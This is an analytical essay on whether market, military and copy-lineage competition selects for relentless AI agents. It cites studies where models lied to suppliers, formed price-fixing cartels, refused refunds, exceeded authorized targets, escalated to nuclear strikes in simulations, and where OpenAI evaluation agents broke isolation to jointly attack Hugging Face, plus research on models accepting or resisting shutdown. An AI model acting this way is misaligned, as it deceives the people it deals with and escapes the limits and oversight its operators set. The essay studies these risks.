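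How fast wealth moves depends on the market. The 430 flips in the earlier example would take over a year at one a day, and about seven hours at one a minute. Blume and Easley suggest that in slow markets, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from each other faster than they trade, while in developed financial markets trading may be much faster than learning. AI agents could help learning catch up with trading, because an owner can replace a losing agent with a copy of a winning one long before the loser runs out of money.

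## Which AI agents buyers and developers keep

So far, few AI agents earn enough to cover their own costs. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test by Andon Labs, AI models come up with real businesses and compete to make the most profit. By December 2026, one of these businesses, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

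AI agents last only as long as somebody pays for them, so people still do most of the selecting. Developers decide which models to train further and which to retire, and customers decide which to pay for. Their choices can produce docile agents, as breeders have produced docile dogs, but only if they want docility and can recognize it.

### Why customers buy agents

Google Maps is a tool that scores the possible routes and shows you the best one, but you do the driving. A self-driving taxi is an agent because it also does the driving. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will usually displace tools, because people only want directions in order to reach their destination.

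Speed also favors agents. If human review takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the rate of trading. As the program improves, the firm gains more by removing the person. People also become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where players consult programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, programs were increasingly winning by exploiting mistakes by the opposing program's human partner, some as trivial as a misclick.

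Gwern adds that a system that can act learns better, because it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can also limit itself to answering questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the switch to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

The market has moved toward agentic AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that developers are trying to build it because their users want it. In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promotes the model's ability to fill in online forms and to install and test software on its own.

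This is good evidence that customers pay for autonomy, but an autonomous agent can still have limits. Suppose an insurer's agent settles a claim in one minute and a human review takes nine more. Dropping every review makes the insurer ten times as fast. If the insurer reviews only the riskiest 1% of claims, the average claim takes 1.09 minutes, so it keeps over 90% of that speed. High-frequency trading firms similarly let their programs run with little supervision but allow them only a narrow range of actions.

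### How much goal-pursuit is worth paying for

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) explains that a goal-directed system lets a buyer state an objective without having to work out the steps. Goal-directedness ranges from a thermostat, which has a little, to a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading your house, buying research and building a vast mining empire. What Grace calls weak pseudo-agents fall somewhere in between. They make an outcome much more likely but don't search for new routes to it or try to become more coherent. For example, a robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, which wouldn't push it to become a maximizer.

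Buyers may want agents that pursue goals much less relentlessly. People can rarely specify exactly what they want, and the harder a system pursues a slightly wrong objective, the more unwanted things it does. Grace notes that employers often prefer employees who predictably follow rules to ones who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. Even an owner who shared all of an agent's values might distrust its calculations and limit what it could do with the company's bank account.

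Buyers have more reason to prefer a constrained agent when they pay for more of the damage agents do. Suppose a constrained agent earns a firm $100,000 a year. An unconstrained one earns $110,000 but has a 2% chance each year of doing $1 million of damage, an expected cost of $20,000 a year. If the firm pays for all the damage, the constrained agent is worth $10,000 more a year. If the firm pays for only a quarter of it, the unconstrained agent is worth $5,000 more. Grace expects markets to favor more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people, but sees no reason to expect a very high degree of agency.

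Constraints can also be fairly cheap to add. A developer could train one trading agent purely for profit, then train a second to copy the first agent's trades when they are legal and do nothing otherwise. This might roughly double the cost of training. Feedback on legality is harder to get than feedback on profit, because profits arrive every day while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

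Grace's broader objection is that the argument compares the strength of economic pressure toward goal-directedness with the degree of goal-directedness a disaster would require, and nobody knows how large either is.

One future that Grace sketched in 2022 already looks dated. In it, customers mostly wanted systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Another sketch has held up better, in which an AI tries to make Walmart profitable much as a businessperson would, by planning and forecasting sales, and has no interest in reorganizing the universe for Walmart's benefit.

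The preference for limited agents could weaken as AI improves. Owners will hand over broader tasks, and a developer racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may care more about being first than about keeping customers' trust. The outcome also depends on how AI improves. A system that quickly redesigned itself many times might stop only when it found nothing left to fix, and so end up coherent regardless of what customers had liked about earlier versions. But if many companies use their AIs to build successors to sell, each generation still has to satisfy buyers who want reliability.

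### What wins over an audience

Buyers and developers can reward only the behavior they see, and Paul Christiano based a forecast on this problem in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Training searches through many possible policies and keeps those that score well. Some of these may be influence-seeking, meaning they behave well because it gets them wider use and more responsibility. Stricter tests remove the less skilled ones and leave those that are better at passing tests. Christiano expected influence-seeking patterns to spread through AI systems unless competition or a deliberate effort suppressed them, and to stop behaving well once people could no longer recover control.

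The forecast is about growth-oriented behavior and doesn't require an agent to have only one goal. Nobody has observed the whole process, but researchers have tested whether training a model to win people's approval makes it less honest, which is a small part of that process.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on both messages and chose one. The first training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning that had led to it. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model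 to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. They used GPT-4o to check the messages for several kinds of harmful content, and its judgments mostly agreed with those of human raters.

The summary of the paper that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives these figures:

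- **Sales:** a 6.3% increase came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.
- **Elections:** a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric.
- **Social media:** a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior.

The sales and election figures combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain is from a version of Llama whose deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from another version, whose sales grew slightly less. The election figures also come from two different models. The table compares figures from the same training run, and all the runs used text feedback. A model no better than its original version would win 50% of the time.

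| Task | Model | Wins against original version | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

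Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed a bombing's reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

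Selecting for approval can therefore erode honesty, but lying doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement in sales. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by 0.32 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, this would account for about a twentieth of the gain. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better. A developer could probably have thrown out the misleading pitches without losing many sales. Disinformation could have mattered more for Qwen's social media posts, where by the same calculation it could explain up to about two-fifths of the gain.

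The experiment didn't test whether the models came to pursue a single goal, or whether they would seek influence in other settings. The audience couldn't check a claim or return a product. El and Zou note that real users can penalize fabrication, which might reduce the effect.

### Ruthlessness and profit

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harsher test. It gives a model $500 and a year to make as much money as it can from a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The model has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, negotiate by email, set prices and handle complaints. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can trade or cooperate, but each gets its own score.

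Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in an early Arena test. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the latest Arena results, from four games among those three models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol won three and finished with an average of $10,530. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094, and xAI's Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930.

All three deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the figure up. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and told another supplier it was paying $1.00. That supplier matched the invented price, so the lie cut the cost of a soda by about a quarter.

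If ruthlessness generally paid this well, the worst-behaved models should earn the most. Results from the solo version don't fit this:

| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Conduct Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, joined or proposed cartels in every Arena game |
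| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices truthfully |

The most and least profitable models in the table were both honest. The models also differ in general ability, which could easily hide a moderate benefit from lying. A better test would run the same model with and without a rule against deception.

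The agent that earns more alone may not win against rivals. Playing alone, Opus 5 earned more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged $9,619. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in six Arena games Opus 5 broke 11 truces and paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game, roughly 1% of its average earnings alone. An earlier pair showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 earned $10,937 alone and GPT-5.5 earned $7,524, yet GPT-5.5 did better in the Arena without deceiving anyone, according to Distill Intelligence's *andon labs*, a summary of the company's work. With so few games, these results could be due to chance.

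The benchmark is clearer evidence that competition selects for persistence. Andon Labs found that the best models tended to use their tools at a steady rate all year and to get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. An agent that loses track of its business partway through the year will earn less than one that doesn't. However, the benchmark only tests persistence at an assigned task that ends after a year.

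The simulation also has unusually few penalties for ruthless agents. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. When models wrote to management, they got an automatic reply and nothing happened. A real business would have to worry about lawsuits and customers who don't come back.

A bad trait can also spread without adding to profit, if it comes with something else that buyers want. GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in fees to run for the simulated year, and GPT-6 Astra costs $810. After fees, Astra's lead shrinks from $1,087 to $381, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Sol lies to suppliers, but many buyers would choose it because it needs far less money up front.

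### Developers that select against overreach

Developers have reasons to remove an agent's tendency to exceed its permissions while pursuing a goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

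This directly counts against relentlessness, because the test rewards a model for failing at a task when success would mean overstepping its limits. Such a change between generations can cancel a trait's market advantage. Astra was also the most profitable model on Vending-Bench, so the change didn't make it uncompetitive. But a model that never oversteps in one test may still do so elsewhere. GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

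This selection can be uneven, as Anthropic's models show. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier versions, joined fewer cartels, and showed none of their deception or power-seeking. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had returned to the old behavior. It planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

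Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and refused every time. Opus 5.5 also earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5 when playing alone, but its refusal to collude can't explain that gap because it had no rivals to collude with. Opus 4.8 may have earned less partly because hostile suppliers found it easier to exploit, a weakness that a developer could fix without making the model lie again.

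Developers can also restrict what customers do with a model. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the attempt because its rules don't allow training on election content. Open-weight models like Qwen and Llama have no such barrier, since anyone can download and train them.

There is less evidence about customers. TechRepublic advises companies to require human approval before an agent refuses a refund or makes a large price change, but doesn't report any company dropping an agent for overreaching. Customers may not need to switch agents, because they can change an agent's instructions. TechRepublic describes a study of AI managers in which an explicit rule against coercion reduced the worst behavior in every model tested. But El and Zou's models became less honest despite being told to stay truthful, so models may stop following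 an instruction when further training rewards breaking it.

### When customers matter less

All this assumes that people keep making the choices. In a 2021 essay, Andrew Critch described a "production web" in which people gradually stop making them. Companies use AI to manage departments and then whole businesses. The most automated companies close deals fastest, so they win business from the others and trade increasingly with each other. Boards and regulators lose track of what these companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

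Critch mainly argues that this process doesn't depend on any particular agent, because if one company slows down, another takes its place. The web as a whole could therefore be relentless even if every agent in it had several values and a limited job.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this reasoning to governments and culture. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and participation. AI that supplies these more cheaply gives institutions less reason to serve people, even if no AI tries to seize power.

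The same change could reverse selection among agents. Suppose restrained agents gain 5% a year on their rivals in sales to people, but lose 2% a year in sales to automated companies that choose agents only on cost. Restraint then spreads while people do more than about 29% of the spending and declines below that share. The people who own these companies could still insist on restraint, but in Critch's story they would lose business to owners who didn't.

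## Military competition

The military version of the argument is about armed forces instead of firms. A force that lets AI choose its moves can act faster than one that waits for officers to decide, and an AI with fewer rules has more options. If forces with fast, unrestrained AI keep winning, forces that restrain their AI will either lose or give up the restraint.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls a general form of this idea military-economic adaptationism. Societies can shape a technology in many ways, but economic and military competition limits which of those ways last. How much freedom societies seem to have depends on the scale we look at. A single government can refuse a weapon for decades, but over centuries the states that have it may conquer or overtake those that don't. So whatever helps states win should spread, but relentlessness may not be what helps them.

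Hendrycks describes a hypothetical war in which leaders expect certain defeat if the enemy gives its AI more autonomy and they don't do the same. If they give their own AI more autonomy, they run a 10% risk of losing control of it. Hendrycks thinks rational leaders may take that risk, because people at war often believe they are fighting for survival.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much worse losing control is than losing the war. Score victory as 1, defeat as 0 and loss of control as −*L*, and suppose that evenly matched sides each win half the time. A country can then expect:

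| | Enemy keeps humans in charge | Enemy hands decisions to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps humans in charge | 0.5 | 0 |
| Country hands decisions to AI | 0.9 − 0.1*L* | 0.45 − 0.1*L* |

If *L* is below 4, a country does better by handing over decisions to AI whatever the enemy does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *L* is between 4 and 4.5, a country does better by handing over decisions only if the enemy does too, so a promise that both sides believe would be enough to prevent it. If *L* is above 4.5, a country that hands over decisions is worse off whatever the enemy does. Hendrycks warns that losing control could mean human extinction, and most people would then put *L* far above 4.5. But a government that sees defeat as the end of its nation may put *L* close to zero.

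The example is about autonomy, and an autonomous agent can still have limits, as the insurer's did.

### Defeat, imitation and procurement

Restraint could disappear because unrestrained forces win wars, because other armies copy the winners, or because governments buy unrestrained AI for wars they expect to fight.

War selects for whatever helps a side win, and speed often does. Suppose a missile-defense battery has 30 seconds to stop a missile heading for the city it protects, and each attempt takes 5 seconds and works half the time. If an officer needs 25 seconds to approve firing, the battery gets one attempt and has a 50% chance of stopping the missile. Without the officer, it gets six attempts and a 98% chance. But a rule that the battery may fire only at objects heading for the city would not lower its chance of success.

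Other rules do put an AI at a disadvantage in combat. An AI that may not strike near hospitals can't attack guns the enemy places there. Hendrycks's point that weaker constraints leave an agent more options applies in such cases, and defeat could select for relentless agents as well as fast ones.

Selection by defeat also requires many wars. Suppose five of ten major powers restrain their AI. Each war is between a restrained power and an unrestrained one, the unrestrained power wins 60% of the time, and the loser adopts the winner's approach. On average, it takes about 19 wars for all ten powers to end up with the same approach, and there is a 12% chance that they all end up restrained. Major powers have rarely fought each other directly since 1945, and 19 wars between nuclear powers might destroy them all.

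The wars that do happen may end in stalemate, which is poor evidence about whose AI was better. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, draws on the work of Trevor Dupuy to argue that people will probably keep offsetting deadlier weapons, including those that use AI, by changing how they fight. Battles would then continue to cause heavy losses without producing a clear winner. This could change if AI became better than people at working out how to use new weapons.

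Imitation is quicker, because an army can learn from wars it didn't fight. But other armies may see that a drone fleet won without knowing which of its features mattered. If the winner's AI was faster and less restrained, they may copy both traits even if only speed helped. Restraint could spread the same way if the winner's AI happened to have it.

Procurement could favor relentless AI without a war, and even if relentlessness were useless in combat. Governments choose weapons based on exercises, simulations and guesses about their rivals, so a mistaken belief that ruthless AI wins could influence what they buy for decades before a battle tested that belief. Procurement is also where governments have the most control, since they write the requirements and can ask for limits.

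### Why armed forces want limits

Commanders need weapons that follow orders. If they can't call off an attack, they can't offer to stop it in exchange for a ceasefire, and an agent that keeps fighting may bring a neutral country into the war. An order to stop can reach an agent almost instantly, so an army doesn't have to give up much speed to keep this control. But an agent that fights only when ordered to can still be extremely violent, as in the earlier example of an army that breeds AI for lethality while fully controlling its reproduction.

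Nuclear deterrence makes unlimited war aims dangerous. Suppose an AI general has captured a disputed province worth 1 to its government. Overthrowing the enemy would be worth 10, but trying would bring a 20% chance of nuclear retaliation, a loss of 100. The expected value of carrying on is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the government does better with a general that stops at the province.

A relentless general that understood the risk would stop there too. It would start again if it believed the chance of retaliation had fallen below about 8%, perhaps because it had found a way to disable the enemy's missiles. Deterrence therefore favors good judgment, and restrained behavior as long as the threat is credible. It doesn't favor an agent that is content with what it has over one that is waiting for a better opportunity.

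### Simulated nuclear crises

The argument requires unrestrained agents to do better than restrained ones. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence from a simulated nuclear crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides stated what they intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match what they had stated. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

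In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for military targets. In 76%, at least one side threatened a large-scale nuclear attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes made a model's action more extreme to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved concessions to the other side.

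Some games had no deadline, while others ended after a set number of turns, and whoever was ahead then won. The win rates below exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Overall win rate | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 50% | 14% |
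| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 33% | 7% |

Escalation did help models win to some extent. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons, and its rivals learned that they could safely exploit its restraint. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won most of the time. But the two most successful models, Claude and GPT-5.2, also limited how far they escalated. Claude threatened large-scale attacks in 64% of its games but never launched an all-out one. GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war even when it faced defeat, and described one set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini was the most erratic of the three and did worst.

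Much of escalation's success comes from the game's rules. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins. Threats of a large-scale nuclear attack count for much less until one side has used a nuclear weapon, which gives both sides a reason to use one. Mutual destruction occurs only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a model can win by destroying its rival's cities without facing retaliation.

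GPT-5.2 won both of the games in which an accident turned its action into all-out war. If those games had counted as losses for both sides, it would have won four of its eight games with a deadline instead of six, while Claude's record would have stayed the same. Nuclear threats and strikes also seldom made a rival back down. The other side de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time.

Accidents are another reason to doubt that constant escalation would work outside the game. In the simulation, each action at the nuclear level has a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the model intended. At 10% per action, the chance of at least one accident in ten actions is 65%. An agent that stays close to all-out war has little margin for error, and a real all-out war could end its lineage.

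The rules also shaped the results in *Age of LLM* (2026), in which 15 models played 54 one-on-one matches of a strategy game. Rushing to launch a nuclear weapon was by far the most successful approach, which the study attributes largely to rules under which both sides launch in secret and at the same time. The top model, GPT-5.5, was unbeaten in seven matches, which the study attributes to its steady play. Winning was also weakly linked to making fewer illegal moves, most of which came from losing track of the state of the game. This is tentative evidence that competition rewards competence.

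### Escalation that depends on the situation

GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in games with and without a deadline that it is hard to call it either restrained or relentless. Payne suggests that training from human feedback made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. The deadline may not have caused the whole change, because the deadline games also used different scenarios, and in some of them the models were told that their country's survival was at stake. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English and asks whether other languages could strengthen a model's restraint.

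*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of a known ending more directly. Four models played 320 games, and 65% of the games under the basic rules ended in war. All of the games ended in war when the models knew there would be exactly ten periods, and 42.5% did when the models could communicate. The models differed widely, and GPT-5's games ended in war 96.3% of the time across all versions. If militaries selected agents on their record in open-ended exercises, they could choose one that seemed restrained but escalated when a real deadline approached.

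Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that older models tended to escalate. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 kinds of action. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three starting situations. All five escalated to some degree, and the nations tended to build up their armed forces even when nobody had attacked them.

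Models that developers had trained to be safe rarely launched nuclear attacks. In the peaceful starting situation, these attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's. They made up about 7% of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training, though it was also worse at following instructions. Safety training can apparently reduce escalation a lot. But we can't tell from this experiment whether escalating models would outcompete restrained ones, because every nation in a run used the same model and the runs weren't scored for a winner.

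Results like these could affect procurement. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict. If officials score such tests by territory gained, as in Payne's game, they may accidentally select for escalation. They would also struggle to select against escalation. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar escalation in 12 newer models, and nobody can yet verify that an advanced model won't cause a catastrophic escalation.

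### What the United States and China have said

Payne writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", but expects AI to have a growing part in choosing targets and judging how far a crisis might escalate. In November 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that the two countries' competition over AI wouldn't affect the agreement.

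China's account was more general. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The agreement is not very firm. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included what Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Under Bessent's wording, a general could also approve an offensive and let AI run it to the end, with no limit on its aims, and smaller operations might not need a human at all.

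Hendrycks points out that rival nations have agreed on limits to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A promise to keep humans in control is harder to check, because a government can remove the approval requirement with a software update that satellites can't detect. In the earlier example, a believable promise is enough only when *L* is between 4 and 4.5. At lower values each side gains by breaking its promise, so an agreement would need inspections or penalties to hold.

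In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Such a channel could help even if neither side trusts the other's promises about AI, because a government whose system had attacked by mistake could say so before the other responded.

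## Competition among copies of the same agent

An army or a firm that finds a better AI agent can copy it instead of looking for others like it. If the number of copies doubles every hour, one agent becomes 1,024 in ten hours, provided there are enough computers to run them. *AGIs as collectives* predicts that developers will have strong incentives to copy a capable system many times and to connect the copies so they can share what they learn.

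Exact copies of an agent all have the same values, so selection can act only between lineages, meaning groups of copies made from different originals. Which lineage wins may depend on how its copies treat each other.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers emulations, software models detailed enough to behave like particular human brains. A talk from the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the paper's argument to intelligent programs in general and compares the outcome to social insects.

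Shulman expects competition to produce superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Because people work much better at some times than at others, a firm could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape, while a member of a superorganism would accept deletion. The group could also try thousands of teaching methods on copies of one worker and keep only the best result. Regular deletion would also keep the group loyal, because a fresh copy would replace each worker before experience changed its values.

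Operators of today's AI agents already get much of this benefit, because they start an instance for each job and end it when the job is done, without needing its consent. Willingness to be deleted is therefore an advantage mainly among agents that could resist deletion.

Even a small advantage could be decisive, because copying lowers wages. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that firms will keep adding copies of a worker until its wage falls to the cost of running it. Suppose a copy earns $10 an hour and its hardware costs $1. Each new copy is profitable, so firms add more until the wage reaches $1. If a new lineage then does 5% more work per hour, it can pay up to $1.05 for the same hardware, and the older lineage can no longer afford to run. At a wage of $10, the older lineage would have earned slightly less but could still have paid for its hardware.

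Nick Bostrom warned in 2004 that unrestrained competition of this kind could largely eliminate happiness, humor and even conscious experience. In the example, a copy that spent 5% of its time on jokes would earn 95 cents and couldn't pay for its hardware. The copying argument for selection against pluralistic agents is strongest here, because an agent near subsistence can't keep any value that reduces its output. As with trading agents, the argument applies only to copies that must pay their own expenses and to values that cost them money.

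### What shared values save

Human organizations also stop growing at some size because their members want different things. Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) lists the resulting costs, such as monitoring employees, auditing their accounts, and missing good trades because each side suspects the other. These costs grow faster than the number of people. Suppose each of *n* workers produces $100 a day, but mistrust costs the firm $0.10 × *n*² a day. Profit then peaks at 500 workers. If the workers were copies with the same values and this removed 90% of the cost, profit would peak at 5,000 workers.

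Wei Dai suggests that some countries might put their whole economy under the control of copies of one AI system and outcompete countries that refuse to. The copies would only need to all do what the same person wants; they wouldn't have to be coherent maximizers or even have explicit utility functions.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies to Shulman that people can share values perfectly and still coordinate badly. He also doubts that shared values are easy to maintain. Copies that adapt to different jobs may come to value different things, and merging what they have learned into one mind may be impossible. A group that allowed only short-lived copies of a single original would avoid this, but the original might be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also argues that property rights and contracts already provide most of the gains Shulman describes. An emulation could agree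 before its creation that it will end when it can no longer cover its costs, much as farmers have long lived with the risk of starving on their own land.

Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) support Hanson's first point. Groups of four agents running on the same model chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents had no conflict of interest, so the groups lost accuracy only because agents failed to share what they knew or to believe each other.

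### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favors helping others at a cost to oneself. A heritable tendency to help spreads if

*rB* > *C*,

where *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up and *B* is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to have the same tendency. It is normally ½ for full siblings and 1 for exact copies. An animal that gives up ten offspring must therefore bring a sibling more than 20. An AI instance that gives up ten future copies of itself only has to bring another copy 11, so selection can favor giving up everything for a slightly larger gain elsewhere in the lineage.

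Sacrificing for copies spreads only when lineages compete, because relatedness is relative to the population. If every agent on the market is a copy of the same model, helping a copy doesn't make the model any more common. Sacrifice also fails to spread if agents help rivals as readily as copies.

Hamilton's rule predicts which behavior will spread, but what a copy does depends on its goals. Suppose 11 copies each have a 20% chance of finishing a task. If one abandoned its own task to do research that raised the others' chances to 25%, the expected number of finished tasks would rise from 2.2 to 2.5. A copy will make this sacrifice if it wants as many tasks finished as possible, but not if it wants to finish "my task". "My" refers to a different task in each copy, so copies with identically worded goals can still conflict.

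Competition and training could push in opposite directions. When customers pay per finished task, a lineage earns more if its copies sacrifice progress on their own tasks to help the group finish more. But training that scores each copy only on its own task teaches copies not to make that sacrifice.

Language models don't automatically treat a copy as themselves. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models about another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences. The models called it "me" in fewer than 1% of answers. Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to but didn't mention what the model should want or do. Versions that had learned "I am my weights" called the copy "me" 70% of the time. They approved their own shutdown in 74% of cases when an identical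 deployment would take over, but in only 18% when an unrelated one would. A little training on definitions was therefore enough to make models accept deletion more readily for a copy than for an unrelated deployment, which is the pattern that selection favors under Hamilton's rule.

The wording of a prompt can affect whether an agent makes sacrifices for another instance. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) had models earn credits to pay for their own upkeep in a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol usually let itself be shut down to earn 10,000 credits for another instance described as its "continuation", but almost never for one described as a "fork" in an otherwise identical prompt. Claude Fable 5.1 made such sacrifices for nearly every recipient, including models with different weights. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on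 video games. Such indiscriminate generosity more likely comes from training than from competition between lineages, which wouldn't favor it, at least by Hamilton's rule.

### The OpenAI evaluation agents

The clearest case so far of copies cooperating on a large scale is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of one research model, which OpenAI called "highly persistent", and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

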